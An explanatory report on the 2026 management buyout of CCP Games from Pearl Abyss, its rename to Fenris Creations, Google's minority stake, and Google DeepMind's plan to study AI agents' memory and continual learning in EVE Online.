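# Google DeepMind's stake in EVE Online maker Fenris Creations

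## What was announced in May 2026, and who are the parties?

EVE Online is an online space game that has run since 2003. On 6 May 2026 its maker, the Icelandic studio CCP Games, announced that it was leaving its South Korean owner, Pearl Abyss, and changing its name to Fenris Creations. In its press release, Fenris Creations (2026) valued the transaction at $120 million and said that Google had invested in the studio and taken a minority stake. It also announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which would test AI models on an offline copy of the game. Neither side has published the size of the investment, but Game World Observer, an industry news site, reported that the studio's chief executive had told Bloomberg only that it was in the "millions".

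### How EVE Online works

A player of EVE Online flies spaceships in New Eden, a fictional star cluster of 7,805 systems. The game has no ending and no required plot. Players mine asteroids, turn the ore into ships and ammunition, haul cargo, speculate on prices, hunt computer-controlled pirates or become pirates themselves. They fly mostly by giving orders rather than steering or aiming by hand. A player tells the ship to approach or orbit an object, locks on to a target and fires, and the game calculates the result from range, speed, weapon tracking and some luck. Fights therefore depend heavily on the choice of ship and equipment and on how many allies join in.

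New Eden is a persistent world, meaning that it keeps running when a player is away. Prices move overnight, and an alliance can lose territory while its members sleep. Characters keep learning skills in real time while their owners are logged out, and a player can queue up to ten years of training in advance.

The game is also single-shard, meaning that players share one world instead of being split among parallel copies, as in many online games. Everyone outside China plays on a live server called Tranquility, so they all experience the same wars and shortages. China has a separate server called Serenity. On 5 May 2013, Tranquility had 65,303 accounts logged in at once, a record at the time. The technology site Tom's Hardware put the player base in 2026 at about 250,000.

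Players gather the raw materials and build nearly all the ships and ship parts, which they sell to each other on regional markets where supply and demand set prices. In 2007 CCP Games hired an economist to monitor the economy. The in-game currency is called ISK, which is also the abbreviation for the Icelandic króna. Nobody may sell ISK for real money, but the studio sells a token called PLEX for real money. Players can exchange 500 PLEX for 30 days of subscription or sell PLEX to other players for ISK. This one-way exchange from real money to ISK gives in-game property a rough dollar value.

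In "high security" systems, computer-controlled police destroy anyone who attacks another player without cause, but they arrive only after the attack has begun, which can be too late to save the victim. The outer systems, which players call "null sec", have no police and contain many of the most profitable sources of income. Players form corporations, each with a chief executive who assigns roles and can tax members. Corporations combine into alliances, which conquer and hold null-sec systems. The rules permit theft, extortion, market manipulation and most scams.

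When a ship blows up, its owner loses it for good and has to buy or build another. The studio's chief executive, who signs his posts to players with his first name, Hilmar, presented this as a founding idea. In *A New Era*, he wrote that a virtual world has meaning only if it is shaped by risk, loss, renewal and the people who live there (Hilmar, 2026).

### A war between players

In July 2020, EVE Online's large alliances began a war that players called World War Bee 2. More than 130,000 people took part over the following months. The war's costliest battle began on 30 December 2020 in the M2-XFE system and ran into New Year's Eve. Guinness World Records' *Most costly videogame battle* lists more than 5,000 participants and $378,012 in losses.

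The two sides, coalitions called The Imperium and PAPI, fought for 14 hours. Fenris Creations reported in *The Most Expensive Video Game Battle Ever Earns Two GUINNESS WORLD RECORDS™* that 3,404 ships were destroyed, worth a little over 29 trillion ISK. They included 257 Titans, the largest ships in the game. TheGamer, a games news site, reported that 1,304 Titans had joined the battle and that each takes about eight weeks of real time to build. At that rate, the destroyed Titans represented nearly 40 years of combined construction time. The previous record for losses was $302,387, set in a 2014 battle.

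CCP Games described the $378,012 as the "effort-value" of what the players destroyed. Nobody paid that amount to take part. The studio's totals in ISK and dollars imply a rate of about 77 million ISK to the dollar. Much of what was destroyed had come from mining, manufacturing and trade inside the game, some of it over years.

An earlier battle in the same war drew more players than M2-XFE. In October 2020, more than 8,000 players fought for 14 hours in another system, FWST-8, according to CCP Games' *EVE Online Breaks Two GUINNESS WORLD RECORDS™ TITLES in One Day* (2020). A fleet of that size needs people to recruit pilots, stockpile ships, negotiate with allies and spy on enemies for months beforehand. Players organize all of this themselves, using the map and ship statistics that the game's developers supply.

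### The companies

Reynir Harðarson, Þórólfur Beck Kristjónsson and Ívar Kristjánsson founded the studio in June 1997. CCP stood for Crowd Control Productions. Its first product was a board game, *Hættuspil* ("Danger Game"), whose sales helped pay for the development of EVE Online. The game's box carried the name Fenris, from the wolf of Norse myth. Fenris Creations' *FAQ* says the studio returned to that name in 2026 partly because the initials CCP invited confusion with "other entities". Its chief executive has said he had the Chinese Communist Party in mind.

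The headquarters in Reykjavík houses the teams for EVE Online and EVE Frontier. A London studio makes EVE Vanguard, and one in Shanghai helps with EVE Frontier and supports EVE Online in that region. EVE Frontier is a survival game built on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, and its players can program parts of the world. EVE Vanguard is a first-person shooter set in the world of EVE Online, in which players raid crash sites for salvage and must escape alive with it. Neither game has had its full release. As of 1 December 2026, Fenris planned an open beta and then a launch for EVE Frontier in 2027, and early access for EVE Vanguard the same year, according to 2game.info's *EVE OnlineのFenris Creationsが人員削減 ロンドンでも削減を提案* (2026). The EVE games also include a mobile strategy game, EVE Galaxy Conquest.

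Pearl Abyss, which owned the studio from 2018 to 2026, publishes the online role-playing game Black Desert Online and developed Crimson Desert. It bought CCP Games for $225 million, nearly twice what it sold the studio for, as Garratt (2026) pointed out in *For all humanity*, an interview with the studio's chief executive.

DeepMind began in 2010 as an independent London company and became known for programs that learned to play games. According to Google DeepMind, one of the first was DQN, which learned 49 Atari games from scratch. Google bought the company in 2014, when it had about 50 staff; the trade magazine MCV reported a price of roughly $400 million. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, to form Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

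### The people

Hilmar Veigar Pétursson is the chief executive of Fenris Creations and held the same role at CCP Games. He joined the studio from OZ Interactive, an Icelandic firm that built software for 3D virtual worlds, and is not one of the studio's founders. Players also know him as FC Hellmar.

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and is chief executive of Google DeepMind. He started out in games as a programmer on Theme Park, and ran his own London developer, Elixir Studios, from 1998 to 2005. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein structures. He and Pétursson have known each other for about a decade.

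Alexandre Moufarek is one of two other people at Google DeepMind who appear often in connection with the partnership. He spent years in the games industry, including at the publisher Ubisoft. GDC, an annual conference for game developers, listed him among its speakers in March 2026 as product lead of Inception, a team that looks for kinds of play that would be impossible without AI. Pétursson's May post introduced him as a director at Google DeepMind.

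Accounts of Adrian Bolton's position differ. Rock Paper Shotgun's *They have the biggest bullsh\*t detectors on the planet* (2026) called him a "DeepMind co-founder". But MCV, writing when Google bought the company, named the founders as Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, which is the usual list. Pétursson more carefully placed Bolton in the company's "founding team", a phrase that can cover early employees. The studio's convention programme, in Fenris Creations' *EVE Fanfest 2026 is Live Now!* (2026), lists him as a senior director at DeepMind (and misspells his surname). So Bolton is a senior director who joined very early, and Rock Paper Shotgun most likely turned "founding team" into "co-founder".

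### AI agents and context windows

The research partnership concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions and observing the results. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes one such agent, Google DeepMind's SIMA, which receives the picture a player would see on the screen, takes instructions in ordinary language, and plays through keyboard and mouse controls. An agent told to earn ISK in EVE Online might buy ore in one system, fly it to another, lose the ship to pirates on the way, and then have to pick a different route.

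That last step depends on the agent still having a record of the pirates. A model's context window is the limit on how much text or other input it can take into account at once. Information outside the window doesn't directly affect the model's next action unless the model learned it in training or another part of the system stored it and feeds it back in. For a short task, the window may hold everything relevant. But a player in World War Bee 2 might have needed to remember in December who had broken a promise in July, after five months of messages, trades and battles.

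### Timeline

- 6 September 2018: Pearl Abyss announces an agreement to buy CCP Games. The sale closes on 12 October.
- 30 April 2026: Pearl Abyss issues a statement on its sale of CCP Games, which the blogger wilhelm2451 (2026), in *EVE Online Layoffs as CCP/Fenris Reverts to it Pre-Acquisition Problems*, quotes under that date.
- 6 May 2026: CCP Games announces its independence, the name Fenris Creations, Google's minority stake and the research partnership with Google DeepMind.
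- 15 May 2026: Pétursson and Bolton hold a joint session at EVE Fanfest in Reykjavík.
- 21 August 2026: Google DeepMind publishes Moufarek and Bolton's account of the research programme.
- 4 November 2026: Kerr (2026), in *EVE Online developer Fenris Creations is cutting jobs after going independent*, reports a first round of job cuts.
- 30 November 2026: Fenris Creations announces layoffs in Reykjavík and proposes job cuts in London, according to Cutscene's *Le studio d'EVE Online réduit ses équipes à Reykjavik* (2026).
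- 1 December 2026: 2game.info reports that the studio's 2027 plans for EVE Online, EVE Frontier and EVE Vanguard are unchanged.

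## How did CCP Games buy itself back from Pearl Abyss?

The deal was a management buyout, in which a company's own managers buy it from its owner, usually with outside investors. Pearl Abyss sold all its shares in CCP Games for $100 million in cash and rights to $20 million worth of cryptocurrency tokens. That was far less than it paid in 2018, though press accounts differ widely on how much less because they use two different figures for the 2018 price.

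### What Pearl Abyss paid in 2018

Pearl Abyss wanted CCP Games for its expertise as well as for EVE Online. Pearl Abyss (2018) announced that CCP Games would stay an independent developer and that Pearl Abyss would draw on the studio's development and publishing expertise for all its own projects.

Many headlines put the price at $425 million, the most Pearl Abyss could have paid. Futter (2018), in *EVE Online developer, CCP Games, acquired by Black Desert Online publisher*, gave the split as $225 million up front and $200 million deferred and dependent on performance. GamesIndustry.biz's *Eve Online studio CCP acquired by Pearl Abyss* likewise described the total as a cash purchase plus an "earnout" if the studio met certain financial targets. An earnout lets a buyer and seller who disagree about a company's prospects settle part of the price after its results are known.

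Pearl Abyss ended up paying $225 million for CCP, rather than $425 million, because the studio missed its targets. The Reykjavík Grapevine's *CCP, Known For Eve Online, Buys Control From South Korean Parent Company* (2026), citing the Icelandic news site Vísir, corrected the newspaper's own 2018 figure of 46 billion Icelandic krónur to 26 billion for that reason. The Nosy Gamer's blog post *Pearl Abyss Sells CCP Games To CCP's Management Group* (2026), by a blogger who has followed the studio's accounts for years, also gives the final total as $225 million. Inven Global's *Pearl Abyss Provides $100M Guarantee for four Years Following CCP Sale* puts the 2018 purchase at ₩255 billion, or roughly $227 million at that autumn's exchange rates. The 2026 price should therefore be compared with $225 million.

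| Basis of comparison | 2018 | 2026 | 2026 as a share of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront price, in dollars | $225 million | $120 million | 53% |
| Maximum price, in dollars | $425 million | $120 million | 28% |
| Upfront price against 2026 cash only | $225 million | $100 million | 44% |
| Price in Icelandic krónur | 26 billion | 15 billion | 58% |
| Price in South Korean won | ₩255 billion | ₩177.1 billion | 69% |

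The last row matters most to Pearl Abyss, which keeps its accounts in won. The price had fallen by nearly half in dollars but by less than a third in won, because the won had weakened against the dollar since 2018.

Pearl Abyss recorded a gain of ₩30.4 billion on the sale, according to Inven Global. Such a gain is the amount by which the sale price exceeds the business's value in the seller's books, regardless of what the seller originally paid. In its first-quarter earnings letter, Pearl Abyss (2026) listed ₩336.7 billion of assets held for sale and ₩178.2 billion of related liabilities. The difference, about ₩158 billion, was less than the sale price.

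### From rumour to closing

Reports that Pearl Abyss wanted to sell CCP Games appeared almost a year before the deal. Palumbo's *CCP Games Reportedly Put Up for Sale by Pearl Abyss* cited a report by the Korean outlet MTN that Pearl Abyss had asked several game companies whether they were interested. On 23 June 2025, InvestGame's *Pearl Abyss to Sell CCP Games?* added that Pearl Abyss had reportedly appointed an outside underwriter to run the sale.

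None of those companies bought CCP. When the management deal emerged, Palumbo concluded in *Pearl Abyss Dumps EVE Online Back to CCP’s CEO for $120M* that the search for an outside buyer had failed. That is a reasonable guess given the outcome, but Pearl Abyss and CCP have described only a joint review of strategy.

Pearl Abyss held CCP Games through a subsidiary, Pearl Abyss Iceland ehf., whose board decided on 30 April 2026 to sell the studio. Pearl Abyss disclosed the decision in a regulatory filing. According to the Korean news site DigitalToday, the subsidiary would sell all 10,973,763 of its shares in CCP Games to the studio's "current management" for ₩177.1 billion, equal to 15.4% of Pearl Abyss's consolidated assets. The sale closed on 6 May, as expected.

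As a condition of the sale, Pearl Abyss guaranteed the obligations of its subsidiary Pearl Abyss Iceland, up to $100 million, until May 2030. Someone who sells a company normally promises the buyer, for instance, that the company's accounts are accurate and that it has no undisclosed tax debts or lawsuits. If a promise turns out to be false, the buyer can claim damages. Pearl Abyss Iceland made these promises, but its board decided on 25 June to dissolve it, so without the guarantee the buyers would have had nobody to claim against. The guarantee became public only in August, and Inven Global found it in the half-year report that Pearl Abyss filed on 14 August.

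The guarantee covers the studio's condition at the time of the sale. It doesn't oblige Pearl Abyss to help if the studio later runs short of money. Inven Global thought a payout unlikely because managers who had run the company for years would struggle to argue that they hadn't known its condition. Pearl Abyss has set no money aside for a payout.

### The $20 million in tokens

The non-cash part of the price consists of "token acquisition rights", which entitle Pearl Abyss to acquire tokens, units recorded on a blockchain that their holder can keep, spend or sell. The Nosy Gamer's *CCP Games Rebrands To Fenris Creations* (2026) raises the question of whether the studio's phrase "non-cash elements" meant that Pearl Abyss had kept some shares. The April filing suggests it did not, because the cash and the token rights together make up the full $120 million.

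According to DigitalToday, the filing gave the rights a dollar value but did not name the token. Reporters inferred which token it was from what the studio was building. WN Hub's *Pearl Abyss has sold CCP back to its CEO* said only that the tokens were "believed" to belong to EVE Frontier, the studio's blockchain game. Garratt, after interviewing Pétursson at Fanfest, and PocketGamer.biz's *In the Hot Seat* (2026), another interview with him, both tied the rights to that game without qualification. The link to EVE Frontier is therefore close to certain, but the number of tokens and the delivery date are still unknown.

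The studio had used tokens in a deal before. In 2023 it raised $40 million for EVE Frontier from investors including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Bitkraft, who took their stake in the game as an allocation of tokens, according to BlockchainGamer.biz's *CCP Games goes independent with $120 million management buyout*. Pétursson told Garratt that this separate financing keeps EVE Frontier from drawing on EVE Online's revenue and "isolates it as a business risk". Pearl Abyss took on some of that risk by accepting token rights.

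The rights are hard to value from outside. PocketGamer.biz reported that EVE Frontier had only recently moved from a test network of the Ethereum blockchain to one of Sui, a newer blockchain. Developers use test networks to try out software, and the tokens on them normally have no market value. There was probably no trading price on which to base the $20 million, so it is best read as a figure the two sides agreed on. Pearl Abyss also seems not to have received any tokens by the middle of the year. Inven Global listed its cryptocurrency holdings from the half-year report as two dollar-pegged coins and a third token with a book value of zero.

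The same half-year report described the $100 million guarantee as 100% of the sale price, which is true only if that price excludes the tokens. If EVE Frontier never issues a token that people want, Pearl Abyss will have sold the studio for $100 million, or 44% of what it paid.

### Who bought the studio, and with whose money?

In April, Pearl Abyss named the buyer as the current management, and its half-year report identified a company, Second Genesis ehf. These disclosures don't support the claim, made by several outlets, that Pétursson was the buyer. GamesBeat's *Pearl Abyss sells CCP Games to its management for $120M* described the buyer as the management team, "specifically" its chief executive, and the headlines of WN Hub and Palumbo mentioned only him. InvestGame's *CCP Games* (2026) calls the deal a buyout "led by" Pétursson, which is probably an accurate description of his role.

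Pétursson owns the company with partners. In its announcement, Fenris Creations (2026) described the owners as its senior management and "long-term investors". Garratt wrote that the ownership is majority Icelandic and that the investors include private individuals and national pension funds. Google also holds a minority stake. None of these accounts gives the size of Pétursson's holding.

Pension funds are unusual backers for a game developer. Pétursson has long argued that Iceland's funds, which are among the largest in the world per head of population, should invest more in domestic innovation. They put around 40% of their allocation into the Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, and he has suggested redirecting one per cent. He argues that a studio with nearly 30 years of history and stable cash flow is closer to infrastructure than to a technology start-up. "We almost look like a utility,"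 he told Garratt, comparing an investment in Fenris to one in an Icelandic power company. But EVE Online's players can leave more easily than a power company's customers can stop buying electricity, and the studio has two unfinished games to pay for.

In the days before the deal closed, BlockchainGamer.biz listed the source of the cash among its unanswered questions. The list of owners only partly answers it. The studio has not published how much each group contributed or whether the buyers borrowed, and it is unclear whether any of Google's investment went towards the price. Iceland's Arion Bank and the advisory firm Aream & Co. advised the studio on the deal, but that does not show that Arion lent money for it.

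Fenris Creations now has its own board of directors, an arrangement it likened to the one it had before 2018. The chairman is Birgir Már Ragnarsson, co-founder of the investment firm Omega Ventures. The Nosy Gamer used Icelandic company filings and Ragnarsson's LinkedIn page to trace his involvement back to 2005, when he joined the board. The filings first list him as chairman in 2013, and he still held the post when the studio was sold to Pearl Abyss.

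### Why the two companies parted

Pearl Abyss and Fenris Creations gave similar public explanations. Pearl Abyss told investors it had reviewed medium- and long-term growth strategies and decided that a sale to the managers would benefit both companies. It said it remained open to working with Fenris. Fenris also referred to a joint review and listed differences in "operating context, current strategic focus, and long-term priorities".

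Pétursson says the two companies had talked about joint projects and about using the technology behind Black Desert Online in the studio's games, but nothing came of it. "We just never really got around to it," he told Garratt. Eventually the companies asked themselves whether they ever would. He says the deal closed on friendly terms and that he has spent 200 hours playing Pearl Abyss's Crimson Desert.

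Pearl Abyss had a plainer, financial motive. Inven Global's *Pearl Abyss Sells 'EVE Online' Developer CCP Games to Secure Financial Health* reported that CCP's persistent operating losses had hurt the group's finances, and that Pearl Abyss wanted to concentrate its resources on its own new games. The next of these is DokeV, a creature-collecting game.

By April 2026, however, Pearl Abyss was not desperate for cash. Crimson Desert had come out in March and sold five million copies within 26 days, and the company's first-quarter operating profit of ₩212.1 billion was more than the price of the studio. The sale offered Pearl Abyss an end to the studio's losses and fewer distractions for management.

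The Nosy Gamer didn't believe the talk of mutual respect, and thought Pearl Abyss was blaming the studio for problems that were partly Pearl Abyss's own. According to the blogger's earlier post, Pearl Abyss released Crimson Desert more than four years after its original target of late 2021, and revenue from its Black Desert games fell by 55% between 2019 and 2024. The Nosy Gamer calculated that this lost revenue exceeded what Pearl Abyss had spent on CCP Games. These figures suggest that a healthier parent company might have tolerated the studio's losses for longer, though they don't show that the split was hostile.

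Pétursson attributes the lower price to the state of the industry. He told Garratt that investors value game companies differently than they did in 2018, and he spoke to PocketGamer.biz of the "rapid, unplanned disassembly" of the games business, in which he expects more studios to leave their owners. He has a point about the industry, but a buyer also has good reason to explain a low price that way. There is also evidence that the studio itself underperformed, since it missed the earn-out targets in its sale agreement well before the buyback.

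### Why "Fenris"?

CCP Games renamed itself Fenris Creations when it changed owners, because sharing initials with the Chinese Communist Party had become a nuisance. Pétursson called the overlap "a growing collision" in remarks to GamesIndustry.biz that Kotaku quoted. Reporters had called the studio "the other CCP", and employees travelling to the United States had faced questions about the name. "These are not big things, but I can sense where this is going," he said. He thought that if the studio did not change its name while so much else was changing, it might never do so.

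Pétursson chose the new name, Fenris, partly for its meaning. The studio's FAQ associates the mythical wolf, also known as Fenrir, with destruction and renewal. In the same interview, Pétursson connected that to EVE Online, where "death is a serious matter".

The name also fits the studio's history, whether or not he intended it. Fenris Creations' *We are innovators, creating worlds that are limitless and thrilling* gives the company's original name in 1997 as Loki margmiðlun, or "Loki Multimedia". The Nosy Gamer pointed out that Loki is the father of the wolf Fenris in the myths.

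## What exactly did Google buy?

Google bought a minority stake in Fenris Creations, meaning less than half of the company, which does not by itself give it control. Pétursson said the stake cost "millions" but gave neither the exact sum nor the size of the stake, as Game World Observer noted. Google DeepMind's research partnership with the studio is a separate agreement. Much of the confusion in the press came from treating the two as one deal.

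### One investment and one research agreement

Google's lawyers provide the clearest evidence that there were two agreements. The law firm Ashurst says that it advised Google on the minority investment and that a separate team advised Google DeepMind on the research partnership. Chris Grey, a technology mergers and acquisitions partner, led the work on the investment, and Amanda Ludlow, a digital economy partner, led the work on the research agreement. Ashurst refers to the investor only as Google, so it is unclear which company in the Google group holds the shares.

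A shareholder keeps its stake until it sells, while a research agreement usually lasts for a fixed term or until a project ends. Google could therefore sell its shares while DeepMind continues its experiments, or remain a shareholder after the experiments end. The contracts may rule this out by tying the two together, but neither company has said whether they do.

Many reporters named DeepMind as the buyer. The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind is investing in the studio that makes EVE Online* (2026) did so in its headline, and InvestGame's *Fenris Creations* (2026) described a "minority equity participation" by DeepMind. Tom's Hardware's *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions* named Google as the buyer in the headline and DeepMind in the article.

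The mistake is easy to understand, because the title of Fenris Creations' announcement mentioned the research partnership but not the stake. The body gave the research a full paragraph and the investment one sentence. Hassabis, the only person quoted from Google's side, talked about games and research, not shares. DeepMind is also part of Google, so "DeepMind invests" looks like harmless shorthand. PocketGamer.biz's *Eve Online studio CCP rebrands to Fenris Creations* (2026) kept the roles separate and named Google as the investor.

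### Did Google help to pay for the buyback?

Google's investment may have helped fund the buyback, but probably only a small part of it. BlockchainGamer.biz's *Google DeepMind takes a minority stake in rebranded EVE dev Fenris Creations* presented the investment as news about how the buyback "has been financed", but gave no evidence of where the money went. Fenris Creations said only that Google had invested "as part of this transition", which could mean that Google's money went towards the price or just that the two deals happened together.

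Google's money could have taken either of two main routes:

- Google could have bought shares in Second Genesis ehf., the company that Pearl Abyss identified as the buyer. Second Genesis could then have passed the money to Pearl Abyss as part of the price.
- Fenris Creations could have issued new shares to Google and kept the cash to spend on its games. The managers and their other backers would then have had to find the whole price themselves.

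Google probably didn't buy shares directly from Pearl Abyss, whose subsidiary reported selling every share it held to the studio's management.

Ground News' *Pearl Abyss Sells CCP Back to CEO at a Loss* (2026), a collection of press summaries, includes an Icelandic report that Pearl Abyss had sold its stake "to Google and Icelandic investors". The report quotes a company statement that lists Google in the new ownership group, alongside the fund management company Aldir ehf. and the investment company Omega ehf. This suggests that Google bought its shares from Pearl Abyss, but the statement would also be accurate if Google had bought newly issued shares just after the sale closed.

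TweakTown's *Eve Online dev CCP Games changes name to Fenris Creations* took the opposite view, that the partnership "isn't about funding", citing Pétursson's assurance to players that the company was profitable and had "strong reserves". But he was talking about the studio's ability to keep investing in EVE Online, not about how the buyers raised the money for the purchase. Managers still need a lot of money to buy a profitable studio from its owner.

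On any ordinary reading of "millions", most of the $100 million in cash came from somewhere else, whichever route Google's money took. An investment of $3 million would have covered 3% of it, and $10 million would have covered 10%.

### Google did not pay $120 million

Gaming Amigos' *Google DeepMind Takes Minority Stake in Eve Online Developer* described DeepMind's partnership and investment, then stated that "the deal is valued at $120 million", crediting Bloomberg by way of CNET. That figure is the price of the whole studio, but some readers will have thought DeepMind paid it for the minority stake.

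Google also could not have paid $120 million for its minority stake. That would have valued the whole studio at more than $240 million, when Pearl Abyss had just sold all of it for $120 million. The mix-up probably arose because Fenris Creations announced the buyback, the investment and the research together and gave only one price.

### What a few million dollars might buy

The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate of Google's actual stake. They are based on an assumed value of $120 million for the whole company before Google invested.

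The percentage depends on whether the investor buys existing shares or new ones. An investor who buys existing shares pays another shareholder, so the company's value stays at $120 million and the stake is the investment divided by that amount. If the company issues new shares, it receives the cash and its value rises by the same amount. A $10 million investment would then make the company worth $130 million, and the investor would own 10/130 of it, or 7.7%.

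| Amount invested | Stake if the shares already existed | Stake if the company issued new shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $3 million | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| $10 million | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| $30 million | 25% | 20% |

The true valuation may have been quite different from $120 million, partly because the value of the token rights is uncertain. If the studio was worth only the $100 million in cash, $10 million would have bought a 10% stake through existing shares or 9.1% through new ones.

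Borrowing could make a bigger difference. Suppose the buyers had borrowed $40 million of the cash and raised the other $60 million by selling shares on equal terms. An investor who put in $10 million would then own 16.7% of the buying company, because lenders receive interest and repayment instead of shares. Ashurst reports that two of its lawyers advised on "the finance aspects of the transaction", which is consistent with a loan but doesn't establish that there was one.

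Pearl Abyss wanted to leave and sold control of the whole company. Google bought a smaller stake without control, which would normally make each share worth less, but it may have been willing to pay extra because its AI laboratory wanted to work with the studio. The share price could also have reflected the research agreement, for example if Google got cheaper shares in return for technical help.

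### Terms that remain private

Google's influence depends partly on whether it can appoint a director, so even the exact percentage it owns would not show how much influence it has. A shareholder with a 5% stake and a board seat would see the studio's budgets and vote on its plans, but without the seat it might learn little more than what is in the annual accounts. When Fenris Creations announced its new board in May, it did not say whether Google could choose a director or send an observer to meetings.

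Google's rights also depend on the class of shares it bought. Holders of ordinary shares typically vote and receive dividends in proportion to their holdings. Investors can negotiate for preferred shares, which may entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders if someone buys the company. Some investors also obtain a veto over major decisions or the right to match any outside offer. The right to match offers would matter if one of Google's competitors tried to buy Fenris.

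The research agreement would normally contain other important terms, possibly including an exclusivity clause that prevents Fenris from offering the same access to another AI company. Such a clause wouldn't block competitors' access completely, because Fenris released the source code of EVE Online's engine, Carbon, and its graphics renderer, Trinity, in July 2026, as PocketGamer.biz reported. But an engine is only part of a game, so a competitor would presumably still need the studio's permission to run experiments in a full copy of EVE Online.

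The companies also had to decide who owns the results. DeepMind might keep any agents it trains, or Fenris might have the right to put them in its games. The partners say they will explore new kinds of play based on the technology, so Fenris presumably has some right to use it, but whether Fenris would have to pay is unclear. It is also unclear what game data DeepMind may see, and whether it may keep that data or use it to train other models after the partnership ends.

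### Where more details might appear

Later coverage has not filled these gaps. PocketGamer.biz's interview with Pétursson some months after the deal mentioned Google's stake but not its size. The Icelandic reports collected by Ground News named several owners but did not say how much each held.

Iceland's company register may not help much either. Companies there must register their "beneficial owners", the individuals who ultimately own or control them. A form from the register, Fyrirtækjaskrá, defines these as people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, directly or indirectly, or have control by other means. At the $120 million valuation used above, Google would have had to spend more than $30 million on existing shares to exceed 25%. An investor with a smaller stake and no other form of control need not be listed.

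Iceland's legal gazette could provide some clues. When a company reports a change to the register, the gazette publishes a short notice with a letter showing the type of change. In the key printed in Lögbirtingablað (2025), A stands for the board, B for share capital, L for restrictions on dealing in the shares and T for owners. A notice marked B from around May 2026 would suggest that the company had issued new shares, and one marked A could lead to the name of a director chosen by Google. But a typical notice gives little more than the company's name, identity number, town and letter code, so anyone who wanted the details would need the underlying document.

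British records are less promising. Endole, a company information service, listed a single shareholder for the studio's UK subsidiary in late 2025. If the Icelandic company still owns all of that subsidiary, the subsidiary's filings will not show who owns shares in the Icelandic company. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also unlikely to list an investment of a few million dollars separately in its accounts.

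The studio's Icelandic accounts for 2026 will probably be the best place to find out what Google bought, but they will not be ready until 2027. The Nosy Gamer's blog post *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026) gives staff numbers for 2025 from the studio's Icelandic and British filings. Accounts for that year could not show Google's stake, because the year ended four months before the deal. The 2026 accounts may show whether the studio issued new shares, and possibly who owns them. If Google invested through Second Genesis, however, the relevant entry will be in that company's accounts instead.

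## Why study AI agents in EVE Online?

Google DeepMind wants to study AI agents in EVE Online because the game requires abilities that DeepMind's earlier test games hardly needed. Moufarek and Bolton list these as continual learning, memory, long-horizon planning and dealing with many other agents at once. But EVE Online has no score and never ends, so researchers need another way to tell whether an agent is doing well.

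### From Atari to StarCraft II

DeepMind's DQN, published in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari games using only the pixels on the screen and the score. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. It played about as well as a professional games tester, which showed that one learning method could handle many different games. But DeepMind trained a separate neural network for each game, so no network had to stay good at Pong while learning Space Invaders.

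The score made progress easy to measure. On the usual scale for Atari, 0% is random play and 100% is human performance (Google DeepMind, 2020).

Go has too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, so a program has to choose which moves to examine. DeepMind's AlphaGo did this well enough to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which many experts had thought was still a decade away. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. Both still had the advantages of a board game, where the players see the whole board, the rules stay the same, and each game ends with a winner.

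Both programs also used the rules of Go to work out which position a move would lead to. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, instead had to learn from experience to predict the results of its moves. DeepMind still defined its goal through a reward in points or wins.

AlphaStar came closest to the conditions of EVE Online. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top rank, in StarCraft II, a war game in which players run an economy and command armies in real time. They can't see what an opponent is building unless they send a scout. But a match usually lasts less than an hour and the next one starts afresh, whereas EVE players may have to keep trading for years with someone they tricked.

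Moufarek and Bolton conclude that AI could "master any game given a clear objective and enough training". A handful of successes can't establish that for every game, but they do explain why DeepMind is now interested in a world without a clear objective.

### Continual learning

Continual learning means acquiring new skills over time without losing earlier ones. This is hard for neural networks because they store everything they learn in one set of numbers, called weights. Training on a new task changes weights that an older task relied on, so performance on the older task can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, but the stock keeps growing, and someone has to decide which examples to keep.

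Most language models avoid the problem because their weights stay fixed while people use them. An agent built on such a model can still read notes about what it did yesterday, such as a note that a new ship is slow to turn. It is less clear that notes alone can steadily improve how it flies that ship, as months of practice would for a person.

An agent in EVE Online has to retain old skills while revising outdated beliefs. If it learns to mine and then spends three months fighting in a fleet, it should still be able to mine. If the studio weakens a popular warship, the agent has to drop what it believed about that ship but keep what it knows about travel routes and weapon ranges. It also has to revise some of what it knows about prices, because demand will change for the ship and for the minerals used to build it. EVE Frontier could be harder still because its world is programmable.

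### Memory

Moufarek and Bolton use "memory" to mean gathering and retrieving knowledge over periods far longer than a context window covers. An agent would need this memory to decide which pilots may use a corporation's shared hangars. EVE Online's rules permit theft, so the agent should know whether an applicant emptied another corporation's hangar two years ago, and whether the person vouching for the applicant was there at the time.

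Such a history quickly becomes too long for a model, as a rough calculation shows. According to EVE Online's *Server Deep Dive* (2025), the server updates its physics simulation once a second, or 2,592,000 times in thirty days. Suppose the agent records each update in ten tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. By the conversion in Google's *Understand and count tokens*, that is about six to eight English words, enough for "pirate ship approaching, shields at half". The month's record would come to about 26 million tokens.

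Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released to its cloud customers on 18 November 2026, has a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output combined, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The month's record is about 25 times that, so 29 hours of it would reach the limit, or fewer because the model's answers also count.

Ten tokens would be far too few in a fight. With 100 ships nearby and ten tokens for each, the context window would fill in about 17 minutes. The server slows down in very large battles, and an update can take up to ten seconds, according to the player-run wiki EVE University. Updates are then less frequent, but each covers hundreds or thousands of ships.

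At quiet times, though, most updates contain nothing worth recording. The studio's own average is about 0.7 operations per second per player session, counting all the exchanges the server processes. The table compares several ways to keep a 30-day record.

| What the agent records | Tokens in 30 days | Multiple of Gemini 4 Neon's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every update, at ten tokens each | 25.9 million | 24.7 |
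| Every operation, at ten tokens each, playing nonstop | 18.1 million | 17.3 |
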